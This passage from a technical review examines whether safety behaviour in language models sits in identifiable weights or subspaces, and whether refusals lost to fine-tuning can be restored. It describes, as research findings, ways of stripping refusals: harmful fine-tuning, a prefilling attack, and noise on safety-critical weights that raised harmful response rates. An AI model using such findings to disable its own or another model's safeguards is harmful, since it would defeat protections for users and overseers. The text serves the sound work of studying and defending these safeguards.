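An overlap of 0.29 looks low next to the ideal of 1, but it is enormous compared with chance. Suppose each of ten searches picked 1% of the weights at random. The probability that all ten would pick a given weight is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. The probability that at least one would pick it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. The expected overlap is therefore about

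10⁻²⁰ / 0.096 ≈ 10⁻¹⁹

In a model with seven billion weights, ten random sets would almost certainly have no weight in common. NLSR's larger sets contain 20% of the entries, and even its overlap of 0.01 on Mistral is tens of thousands of times the level expected by chance for sets of that size.

Intersection over union is also a harsh measure when there are ten sets. Suppose every search selects the same core, which makes up 80% of its set, and fills the other 20% with weights that no other search selects. The overlap is

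0.8 / (0.8 + 10 × 0.2) = 0.29

With only two such sets, it would be 0.67. An overlap of 0.29 is therefore compatible with a core that makes up anywhere from 29% to 80% of each set. Repeated searches with a fixed cutoff will also select different weights close to the cutoff, so it is unrealistic to expect a score of exactly 1.

The ten datasets for each method came from only two sources. Li and colleagues took one from the method's original study and the other nine from a single collection. The effect of changing the source is clearest for SafeNeuron on Llama-3 8B, after they removed the utility components. Adding the last of the nine similar datasets reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, but adding the original study's dataset last reduced it by 23.7%. The result therefore depends on the source, but comparing two sources can't show whether the overlap would level off after ten.

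### What the shared weights do

The chance calculation shows that the searches have found a stable set of weights, but these weights could matter for almost any text. This is especially plausible for Wanda, because the factor |w| is the same for every dataset. If the typical size of each activation were also the same, Wanda would select identical weights for refusals and recipes. SNIP includes |w| too, but its gradient depends more directly on the response, which may be why Wanda's overlap is about twice as high as SNIP's.

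The fall in overlap after removing utility components makes it possible to estimate how general the shared core is. Let o₁ be the overlap before the removal and o₂ the overlap after it. The ratio of core to non-core components changes from o₁/(1 − o₁) to o₂/(1 − o₂), so

(share of the core that survives) / (share of the rest that survives) = [o₂/(1 − o₂)] / [o₁/(1 − o₁)]

For SNIP, this ratio is 0.22/0.41, or about 54%, so a weight that all ten safety searches selected was roughly half as likely to remain after the removal as a weight that only some of them selected. The ratios for Wanda, SafeNeuron and NLSR are about 28%, 12% and 14%. Much of the agreement between safety datasets therefore comes from components that also matter for ordinary instructions.

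However, SNIP's remaining overlap of 0.18 is still far above chance, and the overlapping weights are the best candidate for a core specific to safety. They could also be general-purpose weights that the single utility dataset missed, or weights that produce the repetitive wording of refusals. To tell these apart, one could repeat the search on ten harmless topics, with a stock answer for each request, and see whether the overlap is just as high.

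The topic of the requests also affects which weights the searches select. Li and colleagues built datasets from single categories, such as drugs or cybercrime, and compared the regions found with each pair of datasets. For SNIP and Wanda, pairs with more similar topics had more similar regions, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations come from only ten pairs, drawn from five datasets, and several were not statistically significant. The correlations for SafeNeuron were weaker, between 0.12 and 0.28.

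Low overlap between searches would not rule out reliable safety weights. Suppose a refusal requires ten steps in sequence, each carried out by different weights. Removing any one step would stop the refusal, so two searches could find completely different sets that both pass the tests of reliability and locality. It would be more informative to zero only the shared core, then zero an equal number of unshared weights, and compare refusals and general accuracy. Li and colleagues leave the link between overlap and behaviour to future work.

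In NLSR's case, low overlap may also mean little because the method selects the largest entries in the LoRA matrices B and A. Like the query and key matrices, B and A can be rescaled against each other without changing the model.

### Projecting updates onto the alignment directions

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a subspace instead of a set of weights. An earlier version was titled *Safety subspaces are not distinct*. The addition of "linearly", which is also in the title of the version published in 2026, narrows the claim considerably.

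They studied five pairs of base and aligned models from the Llama and Qwen families, with between one and seven billion weights. For each weight matrix, they computed the alignment update, Δ_A, by subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's. A singular value decomposition then gave the output directions in which alignment had changed the matrix most. If the columns of U_k are the top k directions, the projection onto them is

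P_k = U_k U_kᵀ

They fine-tuned the aligned model, W_A, and split the resulting change, Δ_T, in two ways:

parallel: W = W_A + P_kΔ_T

orthogonal: W = W_A + (I − P_k)Δ_T

The parallel version keeps only the part of the fine-tuning update that lies along the alignment directions, and the other version keeps the rest. If those directions were specific to safety, the parallel version should preserve much of the effect of harmful training but little of the effect of harmless training.

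The harmless data were 20,000 mathematics problems from MetaMathQA, and the harmful data were 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails. Ponkshe and colleagues measured utility as accuracy on school arithmetic, and GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. One control used randomly chosen directions from the alignment update instead of its top directions, and the other used directions from a random matrix. All three sets of directions kept about the same share of the update's squared length, so any difference in behaviour should come from the choice of directions.

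For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with a quarter of the directions kept, the results were:

| Measure | Aligned model | Top directions | Random alignment directions | Random matrix | Full update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic accuracy | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Harmfulness | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 1.65 | 2.09 |

The top directions kept 43% of the gain in accuracy and 46% of the rise in harmfulness, while the random directions kept about 20% of each. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that alignment directions strongly affect learning in general and are not specific to safety.

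The larger models fit this symmetry less well. The next table gives the same percentages for all five models, with the random matrix as the control.

| Model | Accuracy gain, top | Accuracy gain, random | Harm increase, top | Harm increase, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
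| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

In the three largest models, the top directions preserved about three to eight times as much of the harm as random directions did, but at most 1.5 times as much of the accuracy gain. This suggests that the top directions are somewhat specific to safety. The accuracy figures are rough, because the full gains in these models were only 0.07 to 0.11 and the published values have two decimal places. The pattern was also less consistent when Ponkshe and colleagues trained on mathematics mixed with harmful examples. In that setting, Llama-2 7B had the same accuracy (0.23) and harmfulness (1.91) for all three choices of directions when a quarter of the directions were kept.

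They also tested removal with this mixture, which was 20% harmful. As they removed more alignment directions from the update, harmfulness and accuracy fell together. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, but reduced harmfulness at a similar rate. The accompanying tables can't be used to check this result because they seem to show the parallel version instead. Their values rise towards those of the full update as the share of directions grows.

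### Comparing the directions of different updates

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main output directions of whole updates, because the alignment update might be a poor place to look for a safety subspace. They reasoned that if such a subspace existed, alignment and harmful training should both act within it, in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap more with each other than either does with the update from mathematics training. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the harmful and mathematics updates overlapped most.

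That comparison may be unfair because both kinds of fine-tuning started from the aligned model and used the same settings, whereas alignment started from the base model and took much longer. The shared starting point and settings could explain some of the extra overlap.

To isolate safety from the rest of alignment, they also trained base models on safe answers alone and repeated the tests. The resulting models were not very safe. For Llama-2 7B, this training lowered the harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while the official chat model scored 1.74. The training taught the model little about refusing, so the resulting update is unlikely to show where refusals come from.

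The projections also can't distinguish updates that differ only in their input directions, because P_k acts only on the outputs of a matrix. Suppose one update is uvᵀ and another is uzᵀ, where v and z are orthogonal input directions. Both change the output along u, the first when the input points along v, which might represent a harmful request, and the second when it points along z, which might represent an arithmetic problem. The two updates are orthogonal as changes to the weights, but P_k keeps or removes both together, so they would count as entangled under this test. Projecting on the input side, or on both sides, would separate them.

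### "Not found" and "absent"

The experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues support the claim that the main output directions of alignment and fine-tuning updates do not cleanly separate safety from mathematics. Their own conclusion is broader, as they write that they found no evidence of any linear subspace that captures safety in isolation. Wei and colleagues obtained their six directions per matrix from a model's responses to harmful requests, not from the alignment update, and removing them eliminated most refusals without lowering accuracy. Springer and colleagues also use a different construction, deriving sensitive directions from the Fisher matrix, and Ponkshe and colleagues did not test those directions.

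The size of the subspaces matters too. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, a quarter of the directions is 1,024. If refusals depended on ten of them, the other 1,014 could easily account for most of the effect on both tasks.

A simple mechanism can also lack a fixed subspace. Suppose a model with two weights, a and b, refuses as long as ab is above 0.5, and starts at a = b = 1. Increasing or decreasing both weights equally changes the product fastest, while raising one and lowering the other by the same small amount has almost no effect. A defence that blocked only the first direction would let fine-tuning move the model to a = 1.8 and b = 0.2, where the product is 0.36 and the model no longer refuses. The defence fails because the direction that changes the product fastest shifts as the weights change.

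Li and colleagues suggest further possibilities, including a safety region without sharp boundaries and a mechanism that varies with the input. Other weights might also take over the function of any that a developer freezes. These ideas are hard to test because almost any failed search is consistent with at least one of them. A search can also fail when the activations contain a real signal. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and mathematical prompts activate overlapping subspaces, but Cao and colleagues' classifiers could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Both results are possible because two large subspaces can overlap almost completely and still differ along one useful direction. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can control refusals along such directions in a given model, but they object to the stronger idea that a stable subspace encodes only safety.

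### Stronger evidence for sensitive weights

The best recent evidence for safety weights comes from Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*. They replace the loss on a fixed refusal with S, the average probability that a judge model considers the model's own answers safe. The score of a weight is

ESI(w) = |σ × ∂S/∂w|

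where σ is a standard deviation that estimates how much the weight is likely to vary. Sampling a token is a discrete choice with no gradient, so they approximate each token by a smooth mixture of possible tokens. This avoids a weakness of Bach and colleagues' evidence, because S depends on what the model actually writes.

Qi and colleagues added random noise to the 1% of weights with the highest scores in Llama-3 8B. The harmful response rate on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. The rate was 15.6% with noise on a random 1% of weights, 36.8% with noise on the top 1% by Wanda, and 37.6% with noise on the top 1% by SNIP. They had computed the scores on AdvBench, so the ranking also worked on prompts that were not used to produce it.

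Qi and colleagues don't report the model's general ability after adding the noise, so this experiment doesn't establish locality. But they counted an answer as harmful only if GPT-4o gave it the highest of five ratings, for fully carrying out the request, and a badly damaged model would rarely get that rating.

The harmful response rate rose in every model tested, which the formula behind the score does not fully explain. The formula assumes that safety changes linearly with the weights. If that were true, noise centred on zero would improve safety as often as it reduced it. Curvature may be responsible, or the original models may have been close enough to a safety maximum that most large changes made them less safe.

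In Llama-3 and other models with a standard architecture, the highest-scoring weights were mostly in the middle layers, particularly in the attention matrices that determine what information passes between tokens. Guo and colleagues emphasised the last layer, but the two groups measured different quantities.

In a second, more direct test of separation, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on news classification, medical questions and school arithmetic, training only the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores. The harmful response rate on HarmBench rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, compared with 8.8 to 11.4 points when they trained a random 10%. Performance on the new tasks was about equal. For example, Llama-3 8B reached 78.0% on arithmetic with the selected weights and 77.8% with random ones.

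This result is evidence against the idea that safety and ordinary learning are inseparable. A model seems able to learn a narrow task using only weights that have little influence on refusals. The result doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment, because they left about a third of the weights trainable and used Alpaca, which teaches a general style of answering. Qi and colleagues did not test Alpaca or Dolly, the datasets most relevant to Bach and colleagues' claim.

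A newer paper, *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also gives a positive result for subspaces, combining a "safety-sensitive subspace" with a second constraint on fine-tuning. On Llama-2 7B trained on school arithmetic, they report a harmfulness score of 3.6%, compared with 14.4% for *AsFT*, and accuracy rose from 26.0% to 28.0%. Safety and utility therefore need not trade off in the fixed proportion that Ponkshe and colleagues' projections suggest, although a successful defence does not by itself prove where safety is located.

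These methods constrain fine-tuning to keep it away from sensitive weights or directions. Bach and colleagues claim that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the safety region largely undisturbed without such constraints. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training a random 10% of the weights, even on narrow, harmless tasks, raised the harmful response rate by about ten points. If the safety region consists of the weights to which refusals are most sensitive, ordinary training does not seem to avoid it.

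## Does easy recovery show that safety was preserved?

Even if fine-tuning changes the weights that refusals depend on, the damage might be shallow. Bach and colleagues argue that it is, because refusals come back easily. They reason that if fine-tuning had destroyed the safety mechanism, restoring refusals would require rebuilding it or making large changes to the weights, at the risk of ruining performance on the new task. They restored most refusals with what they describe as small, precise updates, and conclude that the mechanism had survived.

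They do not test the premise behind this conclusion, that refusals would be hard to bring back if the mechanism were gone. If a model with no such mechanism could learn to refuse just as quickly, easy recovery would not be evidence that fine-tuning had preserved the mechanism.

### How the restoration method works

The method needs two sets of texts. The forget set contains 50 harmful examples from HEx-PHI, and the retain set comes from Dolly, the fine-tuning data. The aim is to raise the loss on the forget set as far as possible without raising the loss on the retain set by more than 0.1. Each round has four steps:

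1. Take small training steps and record each change in the weights, s, along with the resulting change in the gradient, y. Because y is approximately Hs, each pair contains information about the Hessian along one direction. L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, turns about ten such pairs into an approximation of the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the loss on the forget set.
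3. Multiply the two to get H⁻¹g, and rescale the result to a length of one. Call this direction u.
4. Update the LoRA weights, θ:

θ_new = θ + ηu − λθ

The number η sets the step size, and λ pulls every LoRA weight towards zero. Bach and colleagues run three rounds and make λ slightly smaller each time.

The inverse Hessian turns the step away from directions in which the task loss rises steeply. Suppose the task loss is the earlier toy loss, with a curvature of 100 along weight a and 1 along weight b, and the forget loss rises equally fast along both. Plain gradient ascent on the forget loss changes both weights equally, so a step of length 0.1 raises the task loss by about 0.25. A step of the same length along H⁻¹g changes almost only b. It raises the task loss by about 0.005 and the forget loss by about 70% as much as the plain step does.

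The actual curvature estimate is much rougher than this. LoRA adds about 17 million weights to Llama-2 7B, but ten pairs describe the curvature in only a few directions. Roughly a third of the pairs come from harmful texts, so the estimate mixes the curvature of the task loss with that of the harmful loss.

Bach and colleagues also rescale s and y to length one before storing them, which discards some of the curvature information the method relies on. In the example above, a step along a gives s = (1, 0) and y = (100, 0), while a step along b gives s = (0, 1) and y = (0, 1). After rescaling, y equals s in both pairs, so the two weights seem to have the same curvature and the method reduces to plain gradient ascent. Steps that mix a and b would keep some of the difference in curvature.

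The signs are also inconsistent. The formula in the main text moves the weights along +H⁻¹g, which raises the loss on harmful examples, but the algorithm in the appendix moves them along −H⁻¹g, which lowers it. The mismatch appears in both Bach and colleagues' preprint and the journal version. It is probably a notation error, because they report that restoration raised the forget loss of Llama-3.1 from 8.8 to 15.5. The code would show which sign was used, but neither version links to it. If the program followed the printed algorithm and the examples contained harmful answers, the step would train the model to give those answers, and any recovery would have to come from the λ term.

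### Results after LoRA and full fine-tuning

The harmful response rate on AdvBench fell in all five models that Bach and colleagues restored.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Original | Fine-tuned | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | LoRA | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | LoRA | 0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | LoRA | 0% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Full | 1.4% | 42.0% | 10.5% |
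| Llama-2 7B | Full | 0% | 52.0% | 22.5% |

After LoRA, the restored models were nearly as safe as the originals. After full fine-tuning, the restored Llama-2 still gave unsafe answers to more than a fifth of harmful requests, about the same share as after LoRA with no restoration. Bach and colleagues connect the weaker recovery to the lower loss correlations under full fine-tuning. This might explain the Llama-2 result, but Llama-3.1 had almost the same correlation under both kinds of fine-tuning, and the method removed 88% of its harmful answers after LoRA but only 75% after full fine-tuning.

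The 3.0% for Llama-3.1 is slightly uncertain. A table of alternative settings gives 5.5% when the retain loss may rise by 0.1, the stated default, and 3.0% when it may rise by 0.2. But elsewhere the same table gives 3.0% for what should be the default settings.

### Shrinking the LoRA weights

LoRA keeps the original model's weights frozen, so setting either of the added matrices, B or A, to zero would restore all of the original model's behaviour, including every refusal. Refusals can therefore be recovered whatever the fine-tuned model has lost, and the λ term moves the weights towards this solution.

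Bach and colleagues do not give a value for λ. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts at 0.1 and falls by 5% after each round. Ignoring the ηu term, three rounds multiply the LoRA weights by

0.9 × 0.905 × 0.91 ≈ 0.74

The shrinkage applies to both B and A, so their product becomes (0.74B)(0.74A), or about 0.55BA. Only 55% of the fine-tuning change is left.

Undoing 45% of the weight change could easily restore refusals even if refusals and the task depended on exactly the same weights. In an earlier example, fine-tuning lowered a model's refusal margin from 4.5 to −0.9. If the margin changes in proportion to the weight change, undoing 45% of it brings the margin back to about 1.5, and the model starts with a refusal again.

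Task performance would fall much less. If the fine-tuned model is at a minimum of the task loss, and the loss is quadratic along the line back to the original model, the same shrinkage reverses only 0.45², or 20%, of the improvement. For Llama-3.1 on Dolly, this would raise the loss by about 0.14. Bach and colleagues report a rise from 1.2 to 1.3.

Other results also look like a partial return to the original model. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first four tokens of the answer so that the model cannot begin with a refusal.

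| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, school arithmetic (GSM8K) | 76.4% | 60.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen, avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 56.3% | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| Llama-2, detecting toxic text (ToxiGen) | 52.9% | 44.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1, success of prefilling attack | 47.4% | 78.4% | 63.0% |
| Qwen, mean loss on Dolly | 3.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Bach and colleagues report four ability scores for each of the three LoRA models, and restoration moved nine of the twelve scores closer to the original model's. They present these improvements as evidence that the method preserves useful abilities. But Qwen's improvement in arithmetic is easier to explain if restoration weakened the fine-tuning that had made it worse, since raising the loss on harmful instructions gives no obvious reason for arithmetic to improve. The rise in the Dolly correlation during restoration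 also fits with weakened fine-tuning.

Shrinkage alone probably doesn't explain the result. It should bring the loss on harmful texts back towards the original model's 8.5, not up to 15.5, so the gradient step must also have had an effect. This assumes that the 15.5 is correct, and the table it comes from has other apparent errors.

Bach and colleagues didn't test shrinkage alone. One could do this by multiplying the LoRA weights by the same factors, without using any harmful examples, and counting the refusals. Setting λ to zero would test the gradient step alone. Their comparison with gradient ascent and GradDiff can't replace these controls, because the formulas they give for those methods have no shrinkage term. Their method's much lower harmful response rate could therefore come from the shrinkage rather than the curvature.

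Recovery was less complete after full fine-tuning, possibly because of how the method works. It updates LoRA weights, which a fully fine-tuned model doesn't have, and Bach and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it. If they added a new LoRA module to the fully fine-tuned model, shrinking that module would pull the model back towards its unsafe state, not towards the original, so the recovery would have to come from the gradient step. But full fine-tuning also did more damage to begin with, which could explain the weaker recovery too, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

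### Recovery from a few safety examples

Other researchers have restored refusals through ordinary training on harmful requests paired with refusals. This avoids the shrinkage problem because the procedure doesn't explicitly pull the weights back towards the original model.

Guo and colleagues found that ten such examples reduced the harmful response rate to zero in models they had fine-tuned on 100 Alpaca examples. Fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples. They take this as further support for their view that the model's internal knowledge of harmfulness stays intact.

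Some of these models had lost other abilities along with their refusals. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples had lowered the MMLU score of the Align-10k version of Llama from 63.1% to 27.6%, barely above guessing. Training on fifty examples still made it refuse again, but hardly improved its MMLU score. The ability to refuse might have survived damage that ruined most other abilities, but it seems at least as likely that refusing is simple enough for a badly damaged model to learn.

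The recovered models may also have learned a cruder safety behaviour than the one they lost. Guo and colleagues checked general ability with multiple-choice and yes/no tests, which usually compare the probabilities of fixed answers. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, could still do well on such tests.

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang et al. needed only one example to restore safe behaviour, the request "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a two-sentence refusal as the answer. They chose it from 256 candidates with an algorithm designed to find the example that best restores the original model's answers to harmful requests without changing its answers on the task. They then trained each damaged model on it ten times. The table shows harmful response rates on HEx-PHI.

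| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repaired models had not learned to refuse everything. When Zhang et al. fine-tuned Llama-3.1 to write database queries, its harmful response rate rose to 18.5%. The safety example brought the rate down to zero, and the model's score on the queries stayed at 98.3%.

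All three models ended up safer than they were originally. Mistral's harmful response rate was 23.6% before any fine-tuning, so reactivating its old safety mechanism would not by itself lower the rate to 16.4%. The example must have strengthened that mechanism or taught the model something new. If one example can do that, then restoring a damaged model's safety with one example is weaker evidence that the old mechanism was still there.

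For a Llama-2 model with a harmful response rate of 95.2%, a refusal example about illegal activity reduced the rate to 0.6%, while one about malware reduced it only to 16.4%. Even the malware example must have changed the model's responses to many other kinds of request, so the model must already have treated different harmful requests as similar in some way. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models still represent harmfulness. But the similarity need not come from safety training, since Guo and colleagues themselves suggest that models learn to represent harmful content during pretraining.

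Zhang et al. attribute the quick recovery to the low rank of the safety gradient. In each weight matrix, the 20 strongest directions account for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared length, depending on the model, and the gradient for one general refusal overlaps strongly with the average over many. But a short, harmless exchange would also have a low-rank gradient. For a single text, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so its rank cannot exceed the number of tokens.

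Recovery took about ten passes whether Zhang et al. had damaged the model with 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. If the repair depended on a mechanism that harmful training gradually wore away, one might expect recovery to take longer after training on more harmful examples. The result could mean that the mechanism is very durable, or that the repair doesn't depend on it.

### Comparing relearning with learning for the first time

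Refusals may return quickly because they are quick to learn. Most begin with one of a few stock phrases, so a model only has to make those phrases likely after a harmful request. Refusals can be removed just as quickly. In an experiment described earlier, Qi, Panda and colleagues removed most of Llama-2's refusals in six updates. By the reasoning that Bach and colleagues apply to recovery, this would show that a mechanism for answering harmful requests had survived safety training. That may well be true, but then both results show only that a language model can switch quickly between behaviours it is already capable of.

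Experiments with fixed openings show why we need a comparison with models that have had no safety training. Guo and colleagues made damaged Llama models begin every answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". The harmful response rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for Align-10k, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version trained on 256 extra safety examples. They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. But a model can continue an apology sensibly just because it has read many apologies. Qi, Panda and colleagues had already seen a similar drop in the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training.

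The same comparison would work for recovery. A researcher could fine-tune the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B on Dolly with the same settings, then train both on 1, 10, 50 and 200 safety examples. Fine-tuning on Dolly would teach the base version to follow instructions, so it would not have to learn that from the safety examples. If the harmful response rate fell below 5% after one example in the chat version but only after 200 in the base version, that would be strong evidence that something from safety training had survived fine-tuning. If both versions needed ten examples, easy recovery would not be evidence of preservation.

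The test should also count refusals of harmless requests, since a model can reach a harmful response rate of zero by refusing everything. Teaching the chat version an unfamiliar rule, such as refusing to discuss cooking, would also help. If one example about soup made it refuse all questions about food but still answer questions about other subjects, the speed of safety recovery would need no special explanation.

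A little evidence favours preservation. Ponkshe and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2 7B on safe answers, but it remained far less safe than the chat model, so the training clearly did not make it safe automatically. This result is hard to compare with Zhang et al.'s, though, because safe answers need not be refusals, and the experiment didn't use the short, explicit refusals that worked so well for Zhang et al.

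Recovery could also be easy because the effects of the recent fine-tuning are fragile. *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* notes that training on narrow data often produces changes that further training easily reverses. If that applies here, safety examples might work partly by disturbing what the model has just learned. Training the damaged model on the same number of neutral examples would test this, as long as those examples did not weaken refusals.

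### Why a successful repair does not locate safety

Even if the base model were much slower to learn, the repair would not show where safety is located. Wang and Veitch tested this kind of inference in Alpaca 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, using truthfulness instead of refusals. An earlier method had located truthfulness in the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to the outputs of those heads made the model's answers more truthful. The same kind of edit at random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the 16 heads seemed to have a special role in truthfulness.

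Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. At the 16 selected heads, the trained edits worked about as well as fine-tuning all the heads, but trained edits at 16 random heads were often just as good. The researchers also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone was enough. None of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

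Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had reached a similar conclusion about facts. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, and looked for where each was stored using causal tracing, which restores a model's activations one group of layers at a time. They then tried to overwrite each fact by editing different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

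Bach and colleagues' restoration is also a trained edit. After LoRA fine-tuning, it changes the same query and value matrices that LoRA changed, because those are the only weights the method can edit. Its success shows that changing these matrices can restore refusals, but not that refusals normally depend on them or that refusals and the task depend on different weights.

One could adapt Wang and Veitch's test by running the restoration in several random quarters of the layers, tuning each run separately. If most choices restored refusals equally well, the success of the repair would be no evidence of where safe behaviour is stored. Removal experiments, such as those of Wei and colleagues, suit this question better because they test whether refusal depends on particular weights. Wang and Veitch likewise say that the strongest evidence for a location would show that it is unique, or at least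 necessary.

### A guard model that lost its harmful–benign boundary

A 2026 experiment also suggests that fine-tuning does not always preserve safety. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models, which screen requests before another model answers them. They used LoRA and 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. IBM's small Granite Guardian refused 85% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards.

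The guard model also lost its internal distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. In the last layer, the distance between the average activations for the two groups fell from 12.19 to 0.00. By contrast, Cao and colleagues found that activations in their 138 chat models still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues suggest that guard models are more vulnerable because they concentrate safety in a few directions.

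The result may reflect a general breakdown of the model more than a specific loss of safety. Granite Guardian's answers were all classed as "ambiguous", which Hossain and colleagues describe as incoherent and off-topic, so the model had not started helping with harmful requests. The test used only 20 harmful prompts and identified refusals by keywords, which is a poor fit for guard models because they normally classify requests. By this measure, LlamaGuard-3 refused only 5% of the prompts before fine-tuning and 15% afterwards. LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard, the other two models tested, both kept most of the distance between their two groups of activations, although WildGuard's refusals fell from 35% to 5%.

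Hossain and colleagues also report a refusal rate of 75% for Granite Guardian, but this comes from a separate run in which they protected the safety directions during fine-tuning. They did not try to repair the collapsed model.

The fine-tuning used LoRA, which left the original weights intact, so deleting the LoRA addition would have brought back both the refusals and the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. The fine-tuned model would therefore have been easy to restore, even though its activations no longer showed any difference between the two kinds of prompt.
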